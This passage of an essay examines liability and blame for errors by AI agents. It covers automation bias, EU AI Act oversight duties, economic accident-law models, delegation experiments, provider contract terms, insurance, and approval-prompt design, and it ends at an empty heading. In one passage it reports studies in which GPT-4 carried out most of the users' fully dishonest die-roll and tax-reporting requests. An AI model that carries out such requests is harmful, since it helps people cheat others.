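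Vasquez fits this description only partly. She could have braked, and she knew that watching the road was her job, so she had much more control than someone approving an agent's two-hundredth request of the day. Her treatment looks unfair when compared with Uber's. Uber left each operator alone for hours at a time in a car that mostly drove itself and did little to check whether they were still watching, so one of them was likely to stop watching eventually.

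One crash cannot show how well the threat of blame works, because nobody knows how many other operators the threat kept alert. But Vasquez already had about as strong a reason to pay attention as the law can give. When Uber resumed testing, it went beyond threats by putting a second operator back in the car and installing a system that raised an alert when the driver looked away.

Evidence on second operators is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two people who watch the same instruments may trust the same faulty aid. But a second operator at Uber could have noticed that the driver was looking at her phone.

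### Requiring human oversight by law

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green adds that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

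Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. This would protect officials from becoming moral crumple zones, though an agency might also give up useful software because nobody had yet run the necessary experiments.

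Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act partly addresses Green's argument. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to an employee who cannot reverse a decision would not satisfy these rules.

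These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027. That list includes hiring, creditworthiness and education, so it would cover the bank's loan agent but probably not an agent that maintains a car rental company's database. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

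Enforcement will be difficult. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator can see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she could catch a mistake. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a stake in the problem, but experiments support the point. In one that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

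The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is probably worth having, but only if the training is good. In the flight simulation with two-person crews, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the aid's output did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

### When an overseer can really override an agent

An overseer needs to recognise a problem and be able to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A stop button gives an overseer power over an agent, but it is useful only if she knows when to press it.

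Recognising a mistake is often the harder part of checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes silently defective, meaning that the code looked fine but was wrong. People who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some had run general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others had seen evidence of it and misread it. The threat of blame might have made them run more checks, but more checks of the wrong kind would still have missed the defects.

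Better displays do not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read a long record of its steps. A new display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, so a company's overseers would probably say that it helped. But it did not make people's final judgements meaningfully more accurate.

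Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also makes people worse at it. Users tire of approval requests, and people who no longer do a task themselves gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users pause at important points, and deployers to rotate overseers and give them regular practice at the underlying work. Their position paper does not test these remedies. Practice would take up some of the time that the agent saves, so many employers will be tempted to skip it.

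Article 14's requirement is easiest to meet when a person can detect an error by checking something other than the agent's own account, and when the action can wait until she has done so. The bank could make its agent show the source payslip or statement beside each figure in a loan decision. If a review then took 30 seconds and caught 90% of errors, catching each error would take less than two hours of work instead of 28. The employee would also have a fair chance of catching the errors her employer might blame her for missing.

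The demand is much harder to meet when an agent acts within seconds or when its mistakes look like good work. Someone has to look for patterns afterwards, as Baum and colleagues propose. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which also includes redesigning or retraining the system. A bank that studied a year of loan decisions might discover that the agent misreads the income of people with two jobs, but too late for the applicants it has already turned down. If somebody must catch each error before it does harm, and nobody can, a high-risk system arguably fails Article 14 however carefully the bank has trained the person who checks its decisions.

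## How liability rules change the care that users and developers take

Holding an employee liable for an AI loan agent's errors will not reduce those errors if she cannot catch them in time. Holding the developer liable might, because the developer can test and retrain the agent. But a bank that knows the developer will pay for all the losses has less reason to check the agent's work. Economists study accident law partly to find rules that give both sides a reason to take care.

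### Shavell's model

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Steven Shavell sets out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). Two parties can each take precautions against an accident, and society wants the lowest possible value of

x + y + p(x, y)h

where x and y are what the two parties spend on care, p is the probability of an accident given that care, and h is the harm it would do. The sum includes the cost of care, so the aim is not simply to have as few accidents as possible. As under Hand's formula, a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is not worth taking.

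In this model, each party minimises only its own cost, which is what it spends on care plus any part of the harm the law makes it pay for. Under a good rule, the choice that minimises each party's own cost is also the best one overall. The model treats liability as a price and does not cover who deserves blame.

### The neighbour's wall

Suppose a builder uses an agent to work out how deep he can safely dig beside a neighbour's wall. In 2% of jobs the agent gets it wrong and the wall falls down, causing $100,000 of damage. The neighbour can do nothing to prevent this. The agent's developer could halve the errors by spending $300 per job on testing, and the builder could catch 60% of the remaining errors by spending $400 on a review.

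| Who takes care | Chance of a collapse | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Developer only | 1% | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 |
| Builder only | 0.8% | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Both | 0.4% | $400 | $700 | $1,100 |

It is best for both the builder and the developer to take care, but the simplest liability rules lead only one of them to do so. If the builder pays for every collapse, he spends $400 on a review because it cuts his expected bill from $2,000 to $800, but the developer doesn't test because it pays nothing. If the developer pays for every collapse, it tests and the builder doesn't review.

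Splitting the cost of harm equally leads only one party to take its precaution. Once the developer has tested, a review would prevent $600 of expected harm but save the builder only $300, which is less than the review costs. Once the builder reviews, testing would prevent $400 of expected harm but save the developer only $200, which is less than the $300 it costs. Each would also rather the other acted. The developer's total cost is $400 if only the builder acts and $800 if only the developer does.

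Now suppose the developer pays for every collapse unless the builder was careless, in which case the builder pays, and the courts count skipping the review as careless. Skipping it would expose the builder to an expected bill of at least $1,000, so he spends $400 on the review. The developer then has to pay for the collapses that still happen, and testing cuts that expected bill from $800 to $400, so the developer tests.

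Ordinary negligence law also works in this example. If each party pays only when it was careless, the builder reviews to avoid a bill of $1,000 and the developer tests to avoid one of $800.

| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder always pays | Builder | $1,200 | Builder |
| Developer always pays | Developer | $1,300 | Developer |
| Each always pays half | One of them | $1,200 or $1,300 | Both |
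| Each pays only if careless | Both | $1,100 | Neighbour |
| Developer pays unless the builder was careless | Both | $1,100 | Developer |

The equal split fails because a careful party still pays half the loss. Under comparative negligence, a careful party pays nothing, so Shavell finds that the rule gives both sides the right incentives no matter how the court would divide the loss between two careless parties. This is reassuring, given how inconsistent mock jurors' percentages were, but the result holds only if courts can tell who was careless.

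### When the review catches little

Suppose instead that the review catches only 10% of errors. The total cost is now lowest, at $1,300, when the developer tests and the builder skips the review. If the builder always pays, a $400 review would save him only $200, so he skips it. The developer doesn't test either, and the total cost is $2,000, the same as if neither were liable. If the developer always pays, it tests, and the total is $1,300.

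The rule that excuses the developer when the builder was careless can now do harm. If a court still requires the review, the builder will spend $400 to prevent $100 of harm, because skipping the review would make him liable for $1,000. This raises the total cost to $1,600. Once the developer has tested, a review is worth its cost only if it catches more than 40% of errors.

Before a court blames a user for not checking an agent's output, it needs to know how well people catch the agent's mistakes. It should not assume that human review catches most of them.

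### How often people use the agent

Shavell distinguishes care, which is how cautiously people do something, from activity level, which is how often they do it. Negligence law controls care much better than activity level.

Suppose the developer's only expenses are testing and any liability, and it passes them on to the builder. If both are careful under negligence law, using the agent costs the builder $700 per job, with $300 for testing and $400 for the review. The neighbours bear another $400 in expected harm, which he ignores. He will therefore use the agent for a job where it is worth only $800 to him, even though using it costs everyone together $1,100. Under strict liability, the developer adds the $400 in expected harm to its price, so the builder uses the agent only when it is worth more than $1,100 to him.

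The difference matters for agents because software can repeat a task so cheaply. If builders used this agent for a million jobs a year, 4,000 walls would fall even if everyone took care, and under negligence law their owners would bear losses of $400 million. A court could hardly solve this by deciding how many jobs the developer should have sold, since, as Shavell points out, courts never find companies liable for producing too much.

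This is an argument for strict liability when an activity stays dangerous despite reasonable care, and American law already applies it to blasting and the transport of nuclear materials. But strict liability has a similar weakness, because potential victims who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid the danger, for example by not building next to a site where agents plan the digging. Shavell shows that none of the usual liability rules controls the activity of both injurers and victims.

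### What courts can and cannot see

A negligence rule encourages only the precautions that a court can check. A court can find out whether the developer ran a standard test, but it would struggle to decide whether the developer should have spent another year looking for a better training method. Under strict liability, the developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if a court couldn't check it.

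Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Shavell notes that a company that starts to investigate a risk may create the evidence that it had a chance to reduce that risk. A developer that tests whether its agent misreads soil reports could have a weaker defence than one that never ran the test.

Courts also misjudge the care they can see, and Shavell gives an example in which this leads to too much of it. An accident would do 100 of harm. Moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10% chance of an accident, while high care costs 5 and leaves a 9% chance. Moderate care is better, since the extra 2 prevents only 1 of expected harm. But a court has a 33% chance of mistaking moderate care for none and only a 5% chance of making that mistake about high care. The company's expected costs are

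3 + 0.33 × 0.10 × 100 = 6.3 with moderate care

5 + 0.05 × 0.09 × 100 = 5.45 with high care

so it chooses high care. The extra care may be whatever is easiest to prove. Shavell's example is a doctor who orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because a court might not believe that she listened to the patient's heart. A developer might similarly add approval requests that users click through, because a log of them looks good in court.

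*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Hans that found no support for the simple version of the theory that jurors make companies pay just for being rich. If jurors did this, it would add to the pressure described above.

Strict liability reduces these problems but does not remove them. If the builder's carelessness is a defence, the court still needs evidence of what he did, and it must still decide what he should have done, which depends on what the developer could have done more cheaply. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability serves victims better when records of how a person and an agent worked together are genuinely unavailable. But it argues that a court should not treat missing records as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

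### Bargains between the developer and the user

The model also leaves out the contract between the builder and the developer, which could correct a bad rule. Suppose the builder always pays and therefore reviews. Testing would save him another $400 and cost the developer only $300, so he should be willing to pay extra for a tested agent. If the developer always pays, it could offer a $500 discount to builders who prove that they review, because each review saves it $600. In Shavell's analysis, competition makes companies take proper care even without liability, provided customers know exactly how risky each product is.

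Customers seldom know how risky a product is. Shavell gives the example of buyers who don't know that an electric pencil sharpener can throw out splinters, and so see no value in a warranty that covers them. Similarly, a builder who cannot tell a tested agent from an untested one has no reason to pay more for the tested one. The neighbour has no part in the bargain between the two companies. If the law made neither of them pay him for damage, they could agree on a lower price and accept the risk that his wall would collapse.

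### Developers who cannot pay

A developer with only $20,000 cannot pay for a $100,000 wall. If the developer always has to pay and the builder doesn't review, testing reduces the developer's expected payment from $400 to $200. That saving is less than the $300 cost of testing, so the developer doesn't test. Testing would be worthwhile only if the developer had more than $30,000 in assets.

Negligence law gives a poor developer a stronger incentive to test. Testing frees it from the whole payment rather than half, so it will test if it has more than $15,000. But the neighbour gets nothing from a developer that tested, however much money the developer has.

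*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) adds that companies that cannot pay damages engage in too much dangerous activity. Its remedies include minimum assets, safety regulation, criminal liability, and making someone with some control over the company pay instead. That last remedy resembles joint and several liability for a deployer that chose a developer with no money.

Even the largest AI companies could not pay for a disaster as costly as COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make the leading developers jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. But careful companies would then have to pay for harm caused by a careless rival, and even their combined assets might not be enough.

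Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would instead make developers pay the government a fee based on the risk they create, and the government would cover the losses in return. A company would pay the fee before any disaster, so it could not avoid paying by going bankrupt afterwards. Setting the fee is difficult, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method designed to reward honest answers.

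### Three versions of strict liability

The rule that worked best for the builder is close to what *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) calls manufacturer residual liability. Under that rule, operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays for the rest, even if the robot had no defect. The main argument for the rule is that a court cannot tell whether a company should have invented a safer robot, but a company that pays for the remaining accidents has a reason to look for one. The manufacturer could also charge for each use to discourage overuse. In the builder's case, the charge for accidents would be $400 per job.

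The proposal's weakness is that the manufacturer pays nothing when the operator was careless. A developer could exploit this by requiring reviews that no busy builder could carry out, then recording every one he missed. Guerra and colleagues see an advantage in manufacturers designing robots to record what operators do. These records would help courts, but a developer has less reason to record its own failures, and the builder could become a moral crumple zone. The proposal also treats the manufacturer as one company, so in the PocketOS case a court would still have had to decide whether the manufacturer was Cursor or Anthropic. Nor does it cover robots that work without any human control.

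Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, starts with accidents in which both sides use the same technology. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, for a total of $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so both end up $25,000 worse off, as they would with no liability. Making the manufacturers pay changes nothing either, because they compensate the owners for their losses but pass the cost back to them.

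This gives buyers too little reason to want safer cars. In one of Shavell's examples, spending $1,000 more on a car's safety reduces its owner's expected losses by $625 and other drivers' losses by the same amount. The improvement is worth $1,250 in total, but the buyer turns it down. Shavell proposes that each side pay its $25,000 to the state. Each then bears $50,000, its own loss plus the payment, so the buyer chooses the safer car.

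Victims would have to rely on their own insurance. Guerra and colleagues object that people have little reason to sue if the state gets the money. Those involved would also want to hide the accident. Shavell thinks electronic records would prevent them from hiding accidents with self-driving cars, but he is unsure about using the rule elsewhere. The rule would not improve much on ordinary strict liability in the builder's case, where only the neighbour loses anything. It might be useful if two companies' purchasing agents damaged each other's businesses, provided somebody could reliably detect the damage.

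Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, is concerned with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He wants strict liability and compulsory insurance, together with extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that tricks and pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

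0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant would receive an extra $20 million.

That sum is 200 times the actual harm, and Weil admits that American courts dislike such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. The sum may still be too low, because, as Shavell explains in a 2008 article, damages should rise when an injurer pays only some of the time, to make up for the times it escapes. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems causes a smaller accident first, the company held liable would have to pay $20 billion, or $200 million per participant, for companies to face the full risk. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first. He also accepts that estimating the chance of catastrophe is very hard, but replies that regulators have to do it too, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

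### Whether strict liability would slow innovation

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Carmakers have had the same worry about liability. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, thought this concern was justified and called it one of the greatest obstacles to deploying self-driving cars faster.

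Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI has benefits that developers cannot charge for, he would rather the government subsidised those benefits than let developers impose risks on other people.

His reply overlooks what people would use instead of the agent. Suppose the builder could hire an engineer for $900, and that walls fall down in 0.6% of her jobs even though she is careful. Adding $600 of expected harm to neighbours brings the total cost of her work to $1,500, while the agent's total, with testing and review, is $1,100. If negligence law covers both, the builder would pay $900 for the engineer or $700 for the agent, so he chooses the agent. If strict liability applies only to the agent, using it would cost him $1,100, so he hires the engineer and more walls fall down. The agent's benefits may exceed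 its risks, but the builder would have to pay for its accidents and not for hers. Applying the same rule to both or subsidizing the agent would avoid this problem.

Strict liability is also an expensive way to compensate people. According to estimates in Shavell's 2008 article, the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Strict liability probably leads to more claims, though each should be cheaper to resolve because nobody has to argue about whether the defendant took enough care. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that many victims already have health insurance, so prices would rise to pay for cover they have already bought. If strict liability made agents only slightly safer, the people it is meant to protect could be worse off.

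### Evidence from real accidents

The theory that liability changes behaviour is better developed than the evidence for it. In 2002 Shavell described the research on whether liability reduces accidents as somewhat limited, and the individual studies he cited concerned cars. Those studies are an imperfect guide to autonomous agents, because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them. A developer usually risks only money and reputation, so liability might affect developers more.

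For users, the experiments on accountability are evidence against the model's assumption that the builder will review carefully whenever a careful review is worth the cost. Even the people Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers followed the AI's wrong answers more often than not, so a user who faces a large bill may pay for a review and still miss the mistake.

Marchant and Bazzi's account of the car industry suggests that manufacturers respond to the prospect of liability by releasing products more slowly, which does not necessarily make them safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to expect AI developers to respond less than the model predicts, including a race for market share and overconfident founders.

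Europe may soon provide better evidence, because the new Product Liability Directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Researchers could compare how developers test agents released before and after that date. They would have to account for companies that rushed a release to stay under the old rules, whose agents might be the least tested.

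## How blame affects the decision to deploy an agent and the way it is built

A company that expects to be blamed for its agent's mistakes can make the agent safer, or it can try to shift the blame to someone else. Using an agent might itself be a way to shift blame. If people forgive a manager more readily when a machine causes harm than when an employee does, she has a reason to replace an employee with a machine that is no better.

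### Whether a machine takes the blame

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each person solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether one of their own answers or one of a delegate's would count. If that answer was right, a third person earned a bonus. Some people could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The third person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set an amount for every possible case before learning what had happened. The table gives the average amounts added.

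| | Own answer wrong | Delegate's answer wrong | Own answer right | Delegate's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate is a human | €0.73 | €0.83 | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Delegate is an algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | €2.38 | €2.70 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm got about 45 cents more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). People who had delegated to a human got only 10 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, but they did not test whether the 45-cent gap was reliably larger than the 10-cent one. People who had delegated to the algorithm also got 32 cents more after a right answer, so the third person may simply have approved of using it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in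 which people rewarded delegators less for choosing a machine.

Advice from a machine seems to protect people from punishment about as much as advice from a human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

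On average, the judges spent 5.4 points on punishing a selfish person who had received no advice, 4.3 on one who had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 on one who had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made almost no difference. The judges thought selfish people were more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human, but did not punish them more. These people had chosen to be selfish, so the results may not apply to someone who follows an agent's advice in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

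### Asking for something without saying it

People may also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported ten rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and made delegating optional. The two experiments had very similar results.

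| How people gave their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. The dial in their experiment exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But chance does not explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial chose the most dishonest setting, compared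 with the one in six expected from random turning.

When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked humans about as often as they asked machines. But human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's agents would refuse. The finding about vague goals concerns people, so it is less likely to become outdated. It is awkward for developers because the main attraction of an agent is that a user can give it a goal and leave out the details.

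Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Other people can also limit the harm. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) let 300 observers pay to report a dishonest instruction and have the cheat's gain given to a charity. The observers reported worse instructions more often, whether they went to a human or an AI, and this cancelled out the extra harm from delegating to AI. However, a company's customers usually can't see the instructions as these observers could.

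It is less clear whether people choose an agent to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A for seven children, and let them delegate the decision. In the first study, of 800 participants, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 7% of those who could delegate to a person. In a second study, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to the AI.

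But when people in the first study explained why they had delegated to the AI, 44% said that it would decide better and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. People who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5), so Hüholt and Szech suspect that some talked themselves into trusting it. Leib and colleagues cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. Companies probably deploy agents more because of cost than because of blame, but the experiments suggest that the people who deploy them may feel less responsible afterwards.

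### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can agree by contract in advance which of them bears many of the losses, so they do not have to rely on people's reactions. The table compares OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to business customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's actions | The user, for actions it takes and content it shares on the user's behalf | The customer, for all activity under its account |
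| Duty to check | Set clear instructions and limits, and review what the agent does | Decide where human review is needed, and warn users to check factual claims |
| Claims by others that the provider will cover | For business customers, claims that output infringes intellectual property | Claims that paid use or output infringes intellectual property |
| Other limits | Test versions come "as is", without this cover | No promise of accuracy; damages capped at the past 12 months' fees; no damages for lost data or profits |

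Suppose a shop has paid Anthropic $6,000 over the past year, and an agent's error costs it $500,000 in lost sales. Under these terms the shop could recover at most $6,000, and probably nothing, because the loss is lost profits. The cap applies as far as the law permits, including to negligence claims.

Both providers promise an indemnity, which pays if someone else sues the customer, but only for intellectual property claims. There is a reasonable argument for this limit. The developer chose the training data, and a customer can hardly check whether a paragraph copies a stranger's book. But the customer decides whether the agent writes birthday cards or handles payroll, which largely determines how much an error will cost. The same argument also supports some cover for errors that come from the model and that the customer could not have found, which neither provider's terms include.

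OpenAI's terms require users to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This standard is close to Hand's formula, but users can't apply the formula well unless they know how often the agent is wrong. OpenAI also makes users responsible for purchases made on their behalf and expects them to monitor their accounts. A user whose agent shops while she is asleep can review a purchase only afterwards, so the duty to monitor gives her no more control over what the agent buys.

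These terms do not bind a stranger whom the agent injures, and some laws limit them, as a Colorado law does for discrimination claims. Loyal Agents, a project that examined AI providers' terms in April 2026, points out that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties to its customers even if the developer of the underlying model accepts none. A careful seller could win business with such a promise if it can afford to keep it.

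### What insurers can do

Insurance is one way to cover liability for an agent's mistakes, but insurers disagree about whether they want the risk. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure other people or damage their property, began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers have started selling AI-specific cover, with limits in the tens of millions for each organisation. A hotel chain should therefore check its policy before letting an agent dose its pools, because if an exclusion applies, the chain would have to pay an injured guest itself.

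An insurer might refuse to cover a new kind of agent because the risk is hard to price. If an agent is known to have a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the insurer can charge the expected cost of $2,000 plus something for expenses and profit. With a new kind of agent, the chance might be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $200 to $20,000. One defect in a shared model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week.

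Insurance can also make accidents more likely. The builder whose agent plans the digging beside a neighbour's wall could spend $400 on a review that prevents $600 of expected harm. If he has full insurance at a fixed price, the review saves him nothing, and he will probably skip it. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer charges $600 less to builders who do the review, he again has a reason to do it, but the insurer has to check whether he does.

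Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. An insurer can leave part of each loss with the customer, set premiums according to individual risk, inspect the customer's work, require certain precautions as a condition of cover, or pay for safety research. Insurers have done all this in some industries, but in others they have underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure outsiders, because customers already punish companies whose products harm them. He proposes that the law should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea.

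Bauer reaches a similar conclusion about inspection through a model of professional firms. Clients can't easily tell which firms have kept people who can catch an AI's mistakes. A firm that has kept them can show it by promising to pay for errors, since the promise would cost a careless firm more. But if an insurer pays and charges both firms the same premium, most of that difference disappears. At fair premiums, the part of the promise that still distinguishes the careful firm is at most

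W + q × K

where W is the firm's own money, K is the insurer's, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals which kind of firm it is. A firm with €1 million of its own and €10 million of cover can promise €11 million. Without an audit, the promise tells clients only as much as €1 million of the firm's own money would. If the audit works half the time, it tells them as much as €6 million would. A deployer that advertises its insurance has therefore shown little about its care unless the insurer has looked.

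### Design choices that move control

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster sends an invoice in a regular supplier's name with a new bank account number, and the agent pays £18,000 into that account. Several design choices could have changed what happened and what anyone can prove about it.

| Design choice | What it could have changed | What it can help to prove |
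|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can pay only accounts on an approved list | Who added the account, or who gave the agent wider access |
| Reversible actions | The payment waits a day, and anyone in the office can cancel it | Whether somebody had a chance to stop it |
| Confirmation prompt | A clerk can refuse the payment | What the clerk saw and what she did |
| Activity log | Nothing, unless someone reads it in time | What the agent read and did, and in what order |
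| Agent identifier | The bank can reject an agent it does not recognise | Whose agent sent the payment |

Permissions and delays are more dependable than a prompt or a log because they work even if nobody notices the fraud at first. They also make it easier to decide who is to blame. If the developer offered an approved list and the wholesaler turned it off, the wholesaler gave up control it had, but without that option it could only accept the risk or do without the agent. Many real cases fall between these two because the safer setting exists but is hard to find, as Railway conceded about its tokens in the PocketOS incident.

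A delay causes the wholesaler little trouble, since few suppliers mind waiting a day. It would be useless for an agent that answers emergency calls, and it can't help with harm that nobody notices during the delay. But a company can often let the agent read and draft at full speed while delaying only the few actions it could not undo.

To be useful as evidence, a log should record what the clerk saw as well as what she clicked, along with the model version and the settings in force. A record that she approved payment 1,184 at 16:52 counts against her. The same log might also show that the screen displayed the supplier's name but not the new account number, which would count against whoever designed the screen. It would be better still to keep a copy that neither the developer nor the wholesaler can alter, because either might later want to change it.

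Identifiers matter most when agents deal with other companies' agents. Arbel and colleagues compare them to the rules that require banks to identify their customers, which tie each transaction to a person. An identifier leads an investigator to the wholesaler, but it does not show that the wholesaler did anything wrong.

### Prompts that give control and prompts that record consent

The clerk's prompt could take two forms. The first appears at the end of the day and reads "43 payments ready. Approve all?" The second appears only for the unusual payment. It shows the old and new account numbers, a note that the new one arrived by email that morning, and the phone number the wholesaler already had for the supplier. The clerk can leave this payment until the next day while the other 42 go out.

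Both prompts produce a record that a human approved the payment, but only the second gives the clerk a reason to refuse, a way to find out whether she should, and time to do so. The first mainly protects the developer, which can later point to her click. A clerk with no realistic way to refuse is in a similar position to the people in the drone experiment who had only one button.

An employer can test whether its approval prompt works by slipping 20 fake invoices with altered account numbers into a month's work and counting how many the clerk stops. If she stops 18, her approval is a real safeguard, and it may be fair to ask why she let a genuine fraud through. If she stops only one, the prompt doesn't work, and it would be hard to blame her for the next fraud. The employer could easily be blamed if it had seen the result and changed nothing. A low number of refusals in ordinary work is much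 weaker evidence that the prompt doesn't work, because a very accurate agent would also give her few reasons to refuse.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to say what real control requires when nobody approves each action. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The best-known account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), sets two conditions.

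The tracking condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The wholesaler wants to pay the people it owes, so an agent that pays whoever sends a convincing invoice fails the condition. An agent that stops when a supplier's account changes comes closer to meeting it.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. A finance manager who tested the agent, set its limits and agreed to answer for it probably meets this condition, but a clerk who doesn't know how the agent matches invoices to suppliers does not.

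An agent could therefore be under meaningful human control without asking for any approvals, and an agent that asks for 200 a day could fail both conditions. This makes the account more useful than a rule that a human must approve every action. Its weak point is that it leaves unclear whose reasons count. The manager wants low costs, the suppliers want prompt payment, and the bank wants to prevent fraud, and an agent can't always satisfy all of them. Meeting the tracing condition also doesn't mean that someone deserves blame, since the careful housing charity could have met it.

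### Finding the agent that failed

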